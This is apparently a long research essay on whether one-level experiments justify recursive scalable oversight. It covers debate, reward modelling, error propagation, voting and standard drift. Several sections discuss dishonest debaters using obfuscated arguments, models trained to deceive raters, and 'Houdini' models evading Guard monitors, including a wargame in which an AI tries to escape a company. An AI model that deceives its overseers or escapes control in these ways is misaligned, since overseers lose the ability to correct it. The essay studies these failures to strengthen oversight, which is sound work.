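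Leike and colleagues argue that nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternations, so recursion could in principle reach a very wide range of tasks. This describes what perfect players could achieve. "For all y" covers every possible breakdown, whereas A(1) reports only the worst one it found. If it misses one, the person may approve a timetable that does not satisfy the formula. The formula also assumes that the person applies φ correctly every time.

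### What the theorems about debate assume

Debate has one advantage over recursive reward modelling, which is that researchers have proved theorems about it that cover many layers of decomposition at once. The assumptions behind these theorems give some idea of what a proof of the inductive step might need.

The original result of Irving and colleagues assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. The judge could be weak because the debaters kept splitting the question until one small claim was left, and the judge ruled only on that. The forum user marie db defends recursive debate on these grounds. In this defense, the debaters find the subclaim on which they are most likely to win, and the human judge evaluates only that one. The defense assumes that evaluating a flaw is easier than finding it.

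Because real debaters have limited computing power, they can run into what researchers call obfuscated arguments. In an example that dates back to Barnes (2020), a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. But finding the false one requires factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The honest debater has to challenge a range, will almost certainly pick one without a factor, and will lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. A 2024 protocol avoids them by giving up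 recursion, but the debaters then have to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check.

The 2025 protocol keeps the recursion and gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator states a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.
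4. At the bottom, human judgement settles the last claim. The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, provided it named the right direction.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one point if the same thing happens in the next round. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by including a false subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can counter the prover in this way without using much more computing power than the prover does.

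According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two conditions must hold for an honest prover to win. The first, provability, is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in the decomposition. The second, stability, is that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. If the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.

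The guarantee gets weaker as the decomposition gets deeper. At depth d, the honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), though the last round alone can be worth up to 1. With ρ = 4, that is 1/16 at depth one and 1/4,096 at depth five. The conditions also have to hold more reliably. To guarantee correct answers more than 95% of the time, the main equilibrium theorem requires that provability and stability each fail on at most one question in 1,600 at depth one, and on about one in 410,000 at depth five. Training must also bring the debaters correspondingly closer to the game's equilibrium. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so real debaters might do well without meeting them. But a debate could meet them at depth one and fall far short at depth five.

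Here depth means layers of decomposition, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens when the debaters of one training round help to judge the next. It also treats human judgement at the bottom as ground truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that safety cases built on debate need extra assumptions about training and deployment to get from success in debate to honesty, and that even honest debaters may disclose information that they shouldn't. (Proofs can fail as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability in a way that didn't work.)

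### "Every level is the same kind of step"

A defender of one-level evidence might reply that premise 3 exaggerates the differences between rounds. In every round, a person judges a model with help from a somewhat weaker one. If the gap between helper and model stays about the same, then S(2), S(3) and S(4) are the same kind of case, and it is reasonable to generalise from success at S(2) to the other two.

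This reply does show that S(2) is evidence about later steps. Someone who had no idea whether assisted judgement works should become more confident about the whole chain after seeing it work once. But the reply supports a stronger conclusion only if the benefit of assistance doesn't depend much on the things that change with k. The existing experiments make that doubtful. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the benefit depended on which parts of the helper's output raters saw and how practised the raters were. If such small changes matter within a level, the larger changes between levels could matter too.

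The weight this reply deserves depends on how strongly the steps are correlated. If they all hold or all fail together, S(2) implies S(5). If each later step independently has a 90% chance of holding, the probability that S(3), S(4) and S(5) all hold is about 73%. The actual correlation is presumably somewhere in between, but a result at a single value of k can't show where, because it can't show a trend. Measuring the same quantity at k = 2, 3 and 4 would be much more informative than measuring it at k = 2 with three times as many raters.

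### "A few levels may be enough"

Another reply is that the argument is correct but doesn't matter much, because developers may need recursion to work only up to the level at which they have an AI system that can take over research on aligning its successors.

This was roughly OpenAI's plan in 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarised the plan as building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and using it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike and colleagues were similarly modest in their 2018 paper, writing that they were aiming at a "minimal viable product" and needed only to be confident that new systems were more aligned than current ones.

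Leike and Paul Christiano, two of the people behind the original proposals, discussed the point on the Alignment Forum with Wei Dai, a longstanding critic of such plans. Leike expected scalable oversight to do "a lot of the heavy lifting" in aligning roughly human-level research models, alongside other methods. He had never seen good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for alignment research for a while. Christiano thought debate or amplification was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, largely because of obfuscated arguments. But he too saw little sign so far that they were a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people. So neither was defending the induction for all k, and they differed mainly over how much obfuscation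 mattered.

Christiano also observed that Leike's case for safety relied on claims about "offense-defense between teams of weak agents and strong agents" rather than on amplification's theoretical limit, the huge tree of people. Leike himself framed the question as whether a smart agent could get something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a motivated supervisor with a similarly smart helper. One could test this directly at each level of capability, without any induction.

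The reply therefore removes the need for a proof that covers every k. But a four-level plan still needs S(3) and S(4), which one-level experiments don't provide. If two levels are enough, one-level evidence is directly relevant to the plan, but only if it comes from tasks like alignment research. Finding bugs or flaws in summaries is at best a small part of that research.

It is also unclear whether people can judge alignment research well enough, even with help. Leike agreed that it will eventually be very difficult to tell good AI-written alignment proposals from ones that only look good. He was less optimistic about philosophy than about technical work, because he wasn't sure that evaluating philosophy is always easier than producing it. In an example from the same collection of exchanges, 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a human reviewer but only 2^100 of them are correct, so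 a system that picked at random from the promising ones would almost never find a correct one. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why rejecting most bad proposals isn't enough.

Leike reasonably replied that if alignment proposals are no easier to evaluate than to generate, people are in serious trouble anyway, because they would struggle to convince anyone that a good human proposal was worth implementing. Wei Dai was more worried that people might adopt a bad proposal too readily, because they find informal arguments with hidden flaws too convincing. He thought the history of philosophy and cryptography shows this.

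The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests narrowing the problem by automating empirical research first. Empirical research is easier to check than conceptual research, which people can do little more than think about. Developers could use the automated empirical research to improve and test oversight methods before relying on them for conceptual research. This seems like the most promising form of the reply, but it requires people to be able to check the empirical work, and the transcripts that Greenblatt struggled with were empirical work.

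### "A failure would have counted, so a pass must count too"

Critics would have counted failure in one-level experiments as evidence against recursive oversight, so they should count success as some evidence for it. But the two results need not be equally informative.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chain would work through to k = 5. If the chain would work, a one-level test has a 95% chance of succeeding. If it wouldn't, the test still has an 80% chance, because most possible problems arise at later levels. A failed test should then lower this person's confidence from 50% to 20%, while a successful one should raise it only to about 54%.

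A better experiment would have to lower the 80%. A test is more informative if a chain that will break later would probably fail it now, for example because the task is close to the limit of what the raters can judge, or because someone has trained the judged model to mislead them. Wei Dai asked Leike how likely he thought each of three outcomes was if developers used recursive reward modelling to work up to philosophical reasoning: that it works, that it clearly fails, or that it appears to work while persuasive but wrong arguments fool everyone. A one-level test can help rule out clear failure. But if the deception would begin only at a later level, the chain is about as likely to pass the test as one that really works, so a pass barely helps to distinguish them.

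## When evaluation errors grow from level to level and when they shrink

A chain of helpers can also fail without any deception, because ordinary mistakes at one level cause further mistakes at the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes would grow or die out, and a simple model shows what this depends on.

Let e(k) be the share of verdicts at level k that are wrong. Then e(1) is the error rate of unaided raters judging A(1), and e(2) is the error rate of raters judging A(2) with A(1)'s help. Suppose the error at each level depends on the error at the level below:

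e(k) = a·e(k−1) + b

Here b is the fresh error, the share of verdicts that raters at level k would get wrong even if everyone at the level below had judged perfectly. The coefficient a is the error transmission. If a is 0.5, each extra percentage point of error at one level adds half a point at the next. Mistakes pass between levels in two stages, and a covers both. A(k−1) learns from wrong verdicts and so gives some bad help, and raters at level k then accept some of it.

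What happens over many levels depends mainly on a:

- If a is less than 1, the error settles. At the settling point, e = a·e + b, so e = b/(1−a). Each level multiplies the remaining distance from this point by a.
- If a is exactly 1, each level adds b, so the error grows linearly.
- If a is more than 1, the error grows geometrically. When b is zero, each level multiplies it by a. (The formula must break down eventually, since no more than 100% of verdicts can be wrong.)

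Now suppose researchers run a one-level experiment and find that e(1) is 4% and e(2) is 5%. This looks reassuring, but all three cases fit it exactly:

| Level | a = 0.5, b = 3% | a = 1, b = 1% | a = 1.25, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 6% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 8% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 6% | 13% | 30% |

The experiment gives one equation with two unknowns, so adding raters would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which column is right. Measuring level three might not show this either, because with 1,000 verdicts the standard error at that level would be about 0.7 percentage points, roughly the difference between the first column and the last.

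Researchers could learn more by deliberately making the helper worse. If they trained a second version of A(1) on verdicts with a 14% error rate instead of 4%, and b stayed the same, e(2) should rise to 10% in the first case, 15% in the second and 17.5% in the third. Several hundred verdicts would be enough to identify the first case, and a few thousand would tell the other two apart. The added mistakes should be consistent, such as always approving a certain kind of flaw, because a reward model fitted to many verdicts averages out much of the random error. This experiment would measure a only at k = 2, and transmission may well be higher at later levels, where people check less of the work themselves.

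A chain's error can also settle at a level that makes its output useless. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, described a memory unit that stores a yes or a no and has a small chance ε of flipping it at each step. If the stored value is wrong with probability e, it is wrong after the next step with probability (1−2ε)·e + ε. Transmission (a = 1−2ε) is below 1, so the error settles, but with b = ε it settles at b/(1−a) = 1/2, where the memory contains no information. With ε at 1%, a value that starts out correct has about a 9% chance of being wrong after ten steps and 43% after a hundred.

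### How much of a helper's error reaches the verdict

One-level experiments give a rough idea of the second stage of transmission, from bad help to bad verdicts. If the helper gives one answer per verdict, the fresh error is the share of verdicts that raters get wrong when the helper is right, and transmission is how much higher that share is when the helper is wrong.

On the difficult sentences in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, this gives a fresh error of 14% and a transmission of 0.41 (55% minus 14%) when raters saw the helper's evidence, reasoning and verdict. When they saw only search results and quotes, the fresh error was about 21% and the transmission 0.15.

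Which display is better depends on the helper. The helper was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, and raters did better with just the evidence. If the same rates held for a helper that was wrong 10% of the time, raters would make fewer mistakes with the full output (18% compared with 22%). A developer who tested only that helper would choose the display that passes on more of its errors. (In a long chain with these rates at every level, both displays would lead to an error of about 24%, so the choice wouldn't matter much in the end.)

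These estimates of transmission are probably too high, because unaided raters also did about 10 points worse on the sentences the helper got wrong, presumably because those sentences were harder. The help itself might therefore account for only about 31 of the 41 points and 5 of the 15. Deliberately varying the helper's errors on the same sentences would remove this problem.

If each verdict relies on one answer, transmission can't exceed 1, because a wrong answer can spoil at most one verdict. If raters never catch the helper's mistakes and add a few of their own, the error rate still climbs gradually towards 100%. It can grow geometrically only if one mistake affects several verdicts.

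Errors could grow from one level to the next when a verdict depends on several pieces of help. Suppose a rater judges a plot summary using three chapter summaries, each wrong 4% of the time, and an error in any one of them makes the verdict wrong. If the errors are independent, the verdict is wrong 11.5% of the time, almost three times the error rate of each chapter summary. Training could also make errors grow. Raters might wrongly approve a few summaries that leave out minor characters, and a model trained on their verdicts might learn to leave out minor characters everywhere.

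Transmission and fresh error may also change from level to level. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds in which a critic model comments on a program and another model revises it. They describe the process using the chance that a correct program stays correct after a revision and the chance that an incorrect one becomes correct. This gives the same recurrence, where b is the chance that a revision breaks a correct program and a is the first chance minus the second.

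When the open model Qwen2.5-Coder critiqued its own programs, the average share of problems it solved on three benchmarks rose from 38.75% to 39.45% after one round, then fell to 38.30% after five. The recurrence can't produce a rise followed by a fall if a and b are constant and a is between 0 and 1. Either the coefficients changed between rounds or they differed between problems, although differences this small could also be noise. Xie and colleagues trained a separate critic, using tests of the revised programs as ground truth. With its critiques, the average reached 41.27% after one round and 42.77% after five.

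These were repeated revisions with the same critic, so they are not levels of recursion. But both critics helped in the first round, and that round alone would not have shown that further rounds would help with one critic and hurt with the other.

### How many steps to take

In the recurrence, error is an amount that passes from one level to the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each step as a contest that the overseer wins or loses. It calls the overseer the Guard and the model trying to get past it the Houdini. In Nested Scalable Oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger, untrusted one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next.

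The chance of winning a contest comes from the Elo system used to rate chess players. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model has a general rating, from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues had models play four games against one another to find out how the game ratings depend on the general one. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. In debate, the Guard judges which of two arguing models is right. In the code game, the Guard tries to flag programs with a hidden flaw. In the wargame, the Guard monitors an AI system that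 is trying to escape from a fictional company, while a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

They expect a game rating to stay flat for models too weak to play, rise linearly with general ability, and flatten again once models play as well as possible. The slope matters most for oversight. In debate and the wargame, stronger models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, both roles improved, but the Guards improved faster. In the code game, the Houdinis improved faster, which is the dangerous pattern because Guards of equal general ability would eventually fall behind.

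To oversee a much stronger model, developers can divide the gap in general ability into n equal steps. All n have to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of winning each one and look for the n that gives the highest product. The calculation is simple if both slopes are 1, so that each extra point of general rating adds one point to both game ratings. Let g be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and let d be the gap between their ratings in the game. Every step then has the same gap, d − g + g/n, and the chance of winning all of them is

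p(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n)

The table shows this for a general gap of 500 points. In one game, the final Houdini is rated 300 points above the first Guard. The other game is so hard for Houdinis that the final one is rated 300 points below that Guard.

| Steps | Win each step (d = 300) | Win all steps (d = 300) | Win each step (d = −300) | Win all steps (d = −300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
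| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% | 96.0% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% | 97.5% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 13.5% | 98.0% | 92.2% |

Two steps work better than one in both games, but in the first game four steps work worse than one. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but they also add contests it could lose, and each contest can only become so easy. Against a Houdini of equal general ability, the Guard is 200 points ahead in the first game and 800 ahead in the second, so however small the steps are, it loses at least 24% of contests in the first game and at least 1% in the second.

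Engels and colleagues also find that a single step appears best when the Houdini has the advantage at equal general ability. As games become extremely hard for Houdinis, the best number of steps approaches g × ln(10)/400, which is about 2.9 for a gap g of 500. So even under very favourable conditions, a long chain isn't the best choice in their model for a gap of this size.

They estimate the chance of successful oversight across a general gap of 400 points, using the slopes they measured and the best number of steps for each game. It is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the wargame. The debate result is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. All four estimates fall as the gap widens.

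Engels and colleagues calculated these figures by measuring single steps and multiplying the results as if the steps were independent. They did not run a chain in which a Houdini that lost one game became the Guard in the next. They acknowledge that in real oversight, dependencies between steps could compound or reduce errors.

If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the estimates are too low. But a Guard can also win a contest and still leave the next model slightly misaligned, which would make the second step harder than it looked when tested alone. The mathematical model behind the estimates leaves out partial successes like this, which are what the recurrence describes. The games also used models that researchers had told to behave badly, and a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch.

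Developers would also have to repeat the process as they built new systems. Engels and colleagues point out that if each attempt carries the same risk, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with each attempt. At the best rate in the table, 92.6%, that chance would fall to about half after nine attempts.

### Voting and its threshold

Engineers often compensate for unreliable parts by taking a majority vote among several. Suppose three helpers judge the same output, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two helpers are, which happens about 0.7% of the time, or about 0.1% with five helpers. When the error rate e is small, three votes reduce it to roughly 3e², so voting reduces smaller error rates by a larger factor.

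Voting doesn't correct errors that all the voters share, and it makes errors more likely on questions that most of them get wrong. If three helpers each independently have a 60% chance of error on a question, their majority has about a 65% chance.

In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann considered a component that outputs the majority of three signals but itself fails with probability ε. If the signals come from three different sources, each wrong with probability η, the output could be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η. This limit is always more than η, so it grows at every stage. But if the signals are three independent copies that should all agree, the limit is about ε + 3η², which can be less than η.

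He then asked what happens if this kind of voting is repeated. When ε is below one sixth, an initial error of less than one half settles above ε. For example, a voting component that fails 8% of the time gives a final error of just over 10%. When ε is one sixth or more, the error drifts towards one half, however accurate the original signals were.

A useful machine has to combine different signals as well as copies of the same one, which makes the limit on ε much stricter. In the construction von Neumann proved would work, each operation on three different signals follows a round of voting, and ε has to be below 0.73%. The number of components also roughly triples with each extra layer, so ten layers would need about 59,000 times as many. Von Neumann called this impractical and developed another method, which sends each message over a large bundle of lines and can make the final error as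 small as desired if ε is small enough.

In assisted oversight, the rater who reads several helpers' answers and gives a verdict does the job of the voting component. Three good helpers are of little use if the rater often misunderstands them. The fresh error of 14% in the fact-checking study is close to the one-sixth threshold and far above the 0.73% threshold. These thresholds don't apply exactly, because a rater does more than count votes, and a majority of several raters would probably do better. But the comparison suggests that oversight needs redundancy among raters as well as helpers.

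Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, but said it would be much more realistic to let their failures depend on each other.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano applied similar reasoning to iterated amplification. If a human and ten copies of a model work together, and a mistake by any copy ruins the result, then a 1% failure rate for each copy becomes almost 10% for the group. The next model learns to imitate the group, so it inherits the group's failure rate. If every round multiplied the rate by ten, a failure rate of one in a million would reach one in ten after five rounds.

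He therefore proposed alternating the step that makes the system more capable with one that makes it more reliable, which he called reliability amplification. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Three copies of the model discuss a decision and each proposes an action.
2. Each copy votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable.
3. The system takes the proposal with the most votes, choosing at random if there is a tie.

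If one copy behaves badly, the other two may outvote it. In the best case they always do, and the failure rate drops from ε to about 3ε², the chance that two copies behave badly at once.

Whether this is enough depends on the initial failure rate. Suppose the capability step multiplies the rate by ten and the reliability step then works as well as it can. A rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the system ends up more reliable than it began. A rate of 1% rises to 10% and then falls only to about 3%. The system becomes more reliable only if it starts below about one failure in 300. A first helper that was right 99% of the time would look very good in a one-level experiment, but under these assumptions it would be too unreliable to build on.

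The best case also requires correct copies to agree, which they do automatically in ordinary voting between computers because all correct copies produce the same output. But a question about a transit system may have many acceptable answers, and two sensible copies may not recognise each other's as acceptable. In Christiano's example, a model picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with good answers can't agree with one another, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. Agreement is even harder over a series of decisions. Three copies may each have a good plan, but once the group adopts one plan, the other two copies may not know how to continue it.

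The copies must also be about equally capable, because a malicious copy that is much more capable than the other two can propose something whose flaws they can't detect. Discussion takes time, which leaves each copy less for the decision itself. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random. If a model reliably fails on certain questions, all three copies will probably fail on them.

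Recursive reward modelling should pass fewer random errors from one level to the next than imitation does. When a model imitates a group that behaves badly 1% of the time, it may learn to behave badly 1% of the time. When it trains on rewards, a 1% chance of a wrong judgement changes the average reward for an action only slightly, so the model should still avoid actions that raters usually judge to be very bad. Averaging doesn't help with actions that raters consistently misjudge.

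### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration that language models can correct errors over a long chain of steps. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves has practically no chance of making them all correctly.

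The system calls a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, separately for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because the reasoning behind them has often gone wrong. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

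The mathematics is encouraging. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the correct answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion per move, or about 0.1% over the whole puzzle. A lead of four votes would give the same reliability over a billion moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a long chain need not use many more votes per step than a short one.

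This is a serious counterexample to the idea that errors must accumulate in long chains of model calls. But it resolves only part of the question about recursive oversight, because the million steps are moves made by one fixed model, not rounds of training.

The puzzle also has several features that oversight may lack. Meyerson and colleagues' method requires each step to be small enough that the right answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. Their model received the strategy in advance, so it only had to follow instructions. They call having models come up with plans and ideas themselves an important area for future work. They say such work may involve uncertainty that can't be removed from individual steps. Deciding whether a research paper has left out an important risk seems to be work of this kind. An early version in which models also choose how to divide up the task gave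 promising results on multiplying large numbers, where every answer is still easy to check.

Votes in the puzzle agree only if they match exactly. But two critiques of the same program could describe the same bug in different words, or be equally good and identify different bugs. A person or another model would have to decide which critiques agree, and that judgement could be wrong too.

Errors were also nearly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Even so, some moves in the full puzzle were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of such cases. The researchers could measure all this because they knew the right move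 at every step, which they wouldn't know at the higher levels of recursive oversight.

### Voting when there is no single right answer

Watts and Sokol drop the requirement that votes match in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model writes an answer and several others vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the first model writes a new answer and the others vote again. There can be any number of good answers, and they don't have to be more common than bad ones.

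They tested this with six checkers and required approval from four. In one task, the user insisted on a wrong answer to a math problem, and the model gave in or made some other mistake 62% of the time. Checking reduced this to 15.6%. In the other task, a customer-service chatbot revealed a password in 22% of preliminary trials, and checking reduced this to 3.2%.

The failure rate can in theory fall exponentially as developers spend more on checking. In the first task, a simple calculation based on average approval rates suggests that reducing failures to one in a trillion would cost about 50 times as much as using no checkers. But some bad answers get through because they win approval more often than others, and when Watts and Sokol account for this, the estimated cost rises to 109 times. In the password task, they observed a failure rate of 3.2% with six checkers. The simple calculation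 predicted 2.2%, and the more careful one predicted 4.2%.

The exponential improvement depends on at least one good answer having a higher approval rate than every bad answer. This held for the answers Watts and Sokol sampled, but they say nobody can guarantee it when the number of possible answers is enormous. It would be especially hard to guarantee in recursive reward modelling, because A(k) is trained to score well with its evaluators, whereas Watts and Sokol did not train the first model to win the checkers' approval. If some bad answer is more convincing than every good one, training may well lead A(k) to produce it, and stricter voting would then favour that answer even more strongly.

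## How the standard of judgement can drift over repeated training

Voting can't correct a mistaken idea of what a good answer is if most raters share it, and that idea can change from one level to the next.

Drift is a gradual change in the raters' standard, whereas an error is a mistake in applying it. Suppose raters think a plot summary should mention every character who affects the ending. A rater who approves a summary without noticing that one of these characters is missing has made an error, and will change the verdict once somebody points out the omission. But after months of working with an AI helper that leaves out minor characters, raters might come to feel that such characters don't belong in a summary. They would then approve the same summary even if somebody pointed out the omission.

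Errors often show up as disagreement between raters, but drift may not, because raters who work with the same helper can all shift together. A change in the standard can also be an improvement, as when raters learn from a helper that a certain coding habit causes security holes and start marking it down. The scores alone don't show whether a change is good or bad, so someone has to compare the new standard with the old one and decide which is right.

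### Why repeated training is exposed to drift

AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, also improved by training repeatedly on its own output. Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as very similar, with the key difference that it lacks an external objective. The same rules of Go determine the winner in every round of training, so a program that starts to overrate a bad opening will lose games, and further training will correct the error. In amplification, the goal is defined only by how the human combines the answers.

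In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues expect the model X to eventually help the human H weigh cost against usefulness. Suppose X gives slightly more weight to cost than H would. Once H relies on copies of X for the weighing, their joint answers lean towards cost, and the next version of X learns from those answers. The training loop has no outcome, like a lost game, that would reveal the shift. The learned imitator H′ is another source of change, because it needs constant updating to predict how H would respond to X's changing answers.

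Christiano and colleagues found that training was stable on their five toy problems, but this is weak evidence about drift. The hand-written program that stood in for H combined answers in the same way throughout. It also received correct answers to the most basic questions about each problem, which kept the training tied to the facts.

In recursive reward modelling, people give new feedback at every level, which should help keep the standard in place. But because users leave more of the detail to the helpers as k grows, the standards for details would come to depend mostly on them.

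Drift can enter at four points in a single cycle:

1. **Assisted judgement.** The helper's comments direct raters' attention. Raters who see twenty comments on a novel's prose and none on its plot may start to judge novels by their prose, especially if they over-rely on the helper.
2. **Fitting the reward model.** The reward model may learn a simpler rule than the one raters use. If the better answers are usually longer, it may learn to reward length.
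3. **Optimisation.** A(k) trains to score highly, which pushes it towards outputs where the reward model's scores and the raters' standard come apart.
4. **Use as a helper.** A(k) then helps to judge A(k+1), whose outputs differ from those A(k) saw in training. What it treats as a flaw in this new material is an extrapolation.

The second and third steps make the reward model diverge from the raters, but the raters' standard may not have changed yet. It changes at the next level if the raters adopt the standard of a helper that learned from that reward model.

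### Small shifts over many levels

Researchers could measure drift by having raters at each level score the same set of outputs. Suppose scores are out of 100 and the average shifts by 2 points at every level. If the shifts are all in the same direction, they add up to 20 points over ten levels. If the direction of each shift is random, the shifts partly cancel, and the total is typically about 6 points.

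There are cases in between. Let ρ be the correlation between any two shifts, so that ρ is 0 when directions are random and 1 when they always agree. After n shifts of 2 points, the typical (root-mean-square) total is

2 × √(n + n(n−1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | After 1 shift | After 4 shifts | After 10 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.3 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

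With one shift, ρ drops out of the formula. A one-level experiment can therefore measure the size of a shift very precisely without showing whether later shifts will go in the same direction. Even a few levels are not enough to show this, since three random shifts all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

There is some reason to expect a positive correlation. Developers train every A(k) to win approval, so each one will probably influence raters to approve whatever such models can easily produce. Developers are also likely to reuse the same base model and rater instructions. But no published experiment seems to have measured ρ for assisted raters.

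### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers have studied the optimisation step most closely. Over-optimisation means training a model so hard against a learned reward model that the reward model's scores stop reflecting what raters want. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines whether this problem gets worse when developers repeat the whole RLHF process.

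The researchers ran four rounds. In each one, the current model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a simulated rater picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers fitted a new reward model to these choices and used it to train the answering model. The simulated rater was itself a reward model, about 100 times the size of the smallest reward models trained on its choices. Its scores, called gold scores, served as ground truth.

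The quantity that training maximised was

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the learned reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model training started from gives it. The second term penalizes moving away from that starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, because the reward model had been trained on answers more like the ones it had to score. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. This counts against the idea that flaws in reward models must compound, at least when each round adds new labels.

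Wolf and colleagues got the best result when they kept the comparisons from every round and restarted training from the same original model each time. When they instead continued training the previous round's model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

These rounds resemble levels of recursion, but the simulated rater had no assistance and applied one fixed standard throughout. The experiment therefore shows how well fresh labels can bring a model back to a fixed standard. In recursive reward modelling, A(k−1) helps the raters who produce the fresh labels at level k, so the drift could affect those labels too.

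### Models that learn from selected outputs

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on model collapse, an older concern about repeated training. Work from 2023 reported that models trained repeatedly on their own output irreversibly lose diversity. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that replacing the old data each round speeds up collapse, while adding new data to it can prevent collapse. The basic problem arises without anyone judging the outputs, so it isn't direct evidence about raters.

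Falahati and colleagues study recursive curation, in which people select from a model's outputs and the model trains on the selection. In their theory, two curators, the model's owner and the public, take turns, each picking one output from a random pool. The chance that a curator picks an output is proportional to e raised to the power of that curator's rating of it.

A simplified version with one curator and pools of two shows how strong the effect is. Suppose half of a model's novels have small casts and half have large ones, and raters shown one of each choose the small cast 73% of the time. If the next model exactly reproduces the mix they selected, 62% of its novels will have small casts. After five rounds the share is 93%, and after ten it is 99.7%. Researchers who stopped after one round would see a modest change that reflected the raters' taste quite well.

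Falahati and colleagues prove that when two curators share some favourites, the proportion of outputs outside those shared favourites shrinks exponentially. If the curators share none, whoever selects first determines what survives, and the other only chooses among what is left. A helper that screened outputs before people saw them would have a similar position to the first curator. In a small test with GPT-2 where both curators wanted sentences of exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds.

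The theory assumes that the curators' preferences never change, so it doesn't describe drift in the raters themselves. The standard the model learns from can still narrow. Once almost all the novels have small casts, raters rarely compare them with novels that have large casts, and a reward model fitted to their latest choices learns almost nothing about large casts. Falahati and colleagues say that a more realistic analysis would let a model's outputs change the preferences of the people who curate the next model, as happens in assisted rating.

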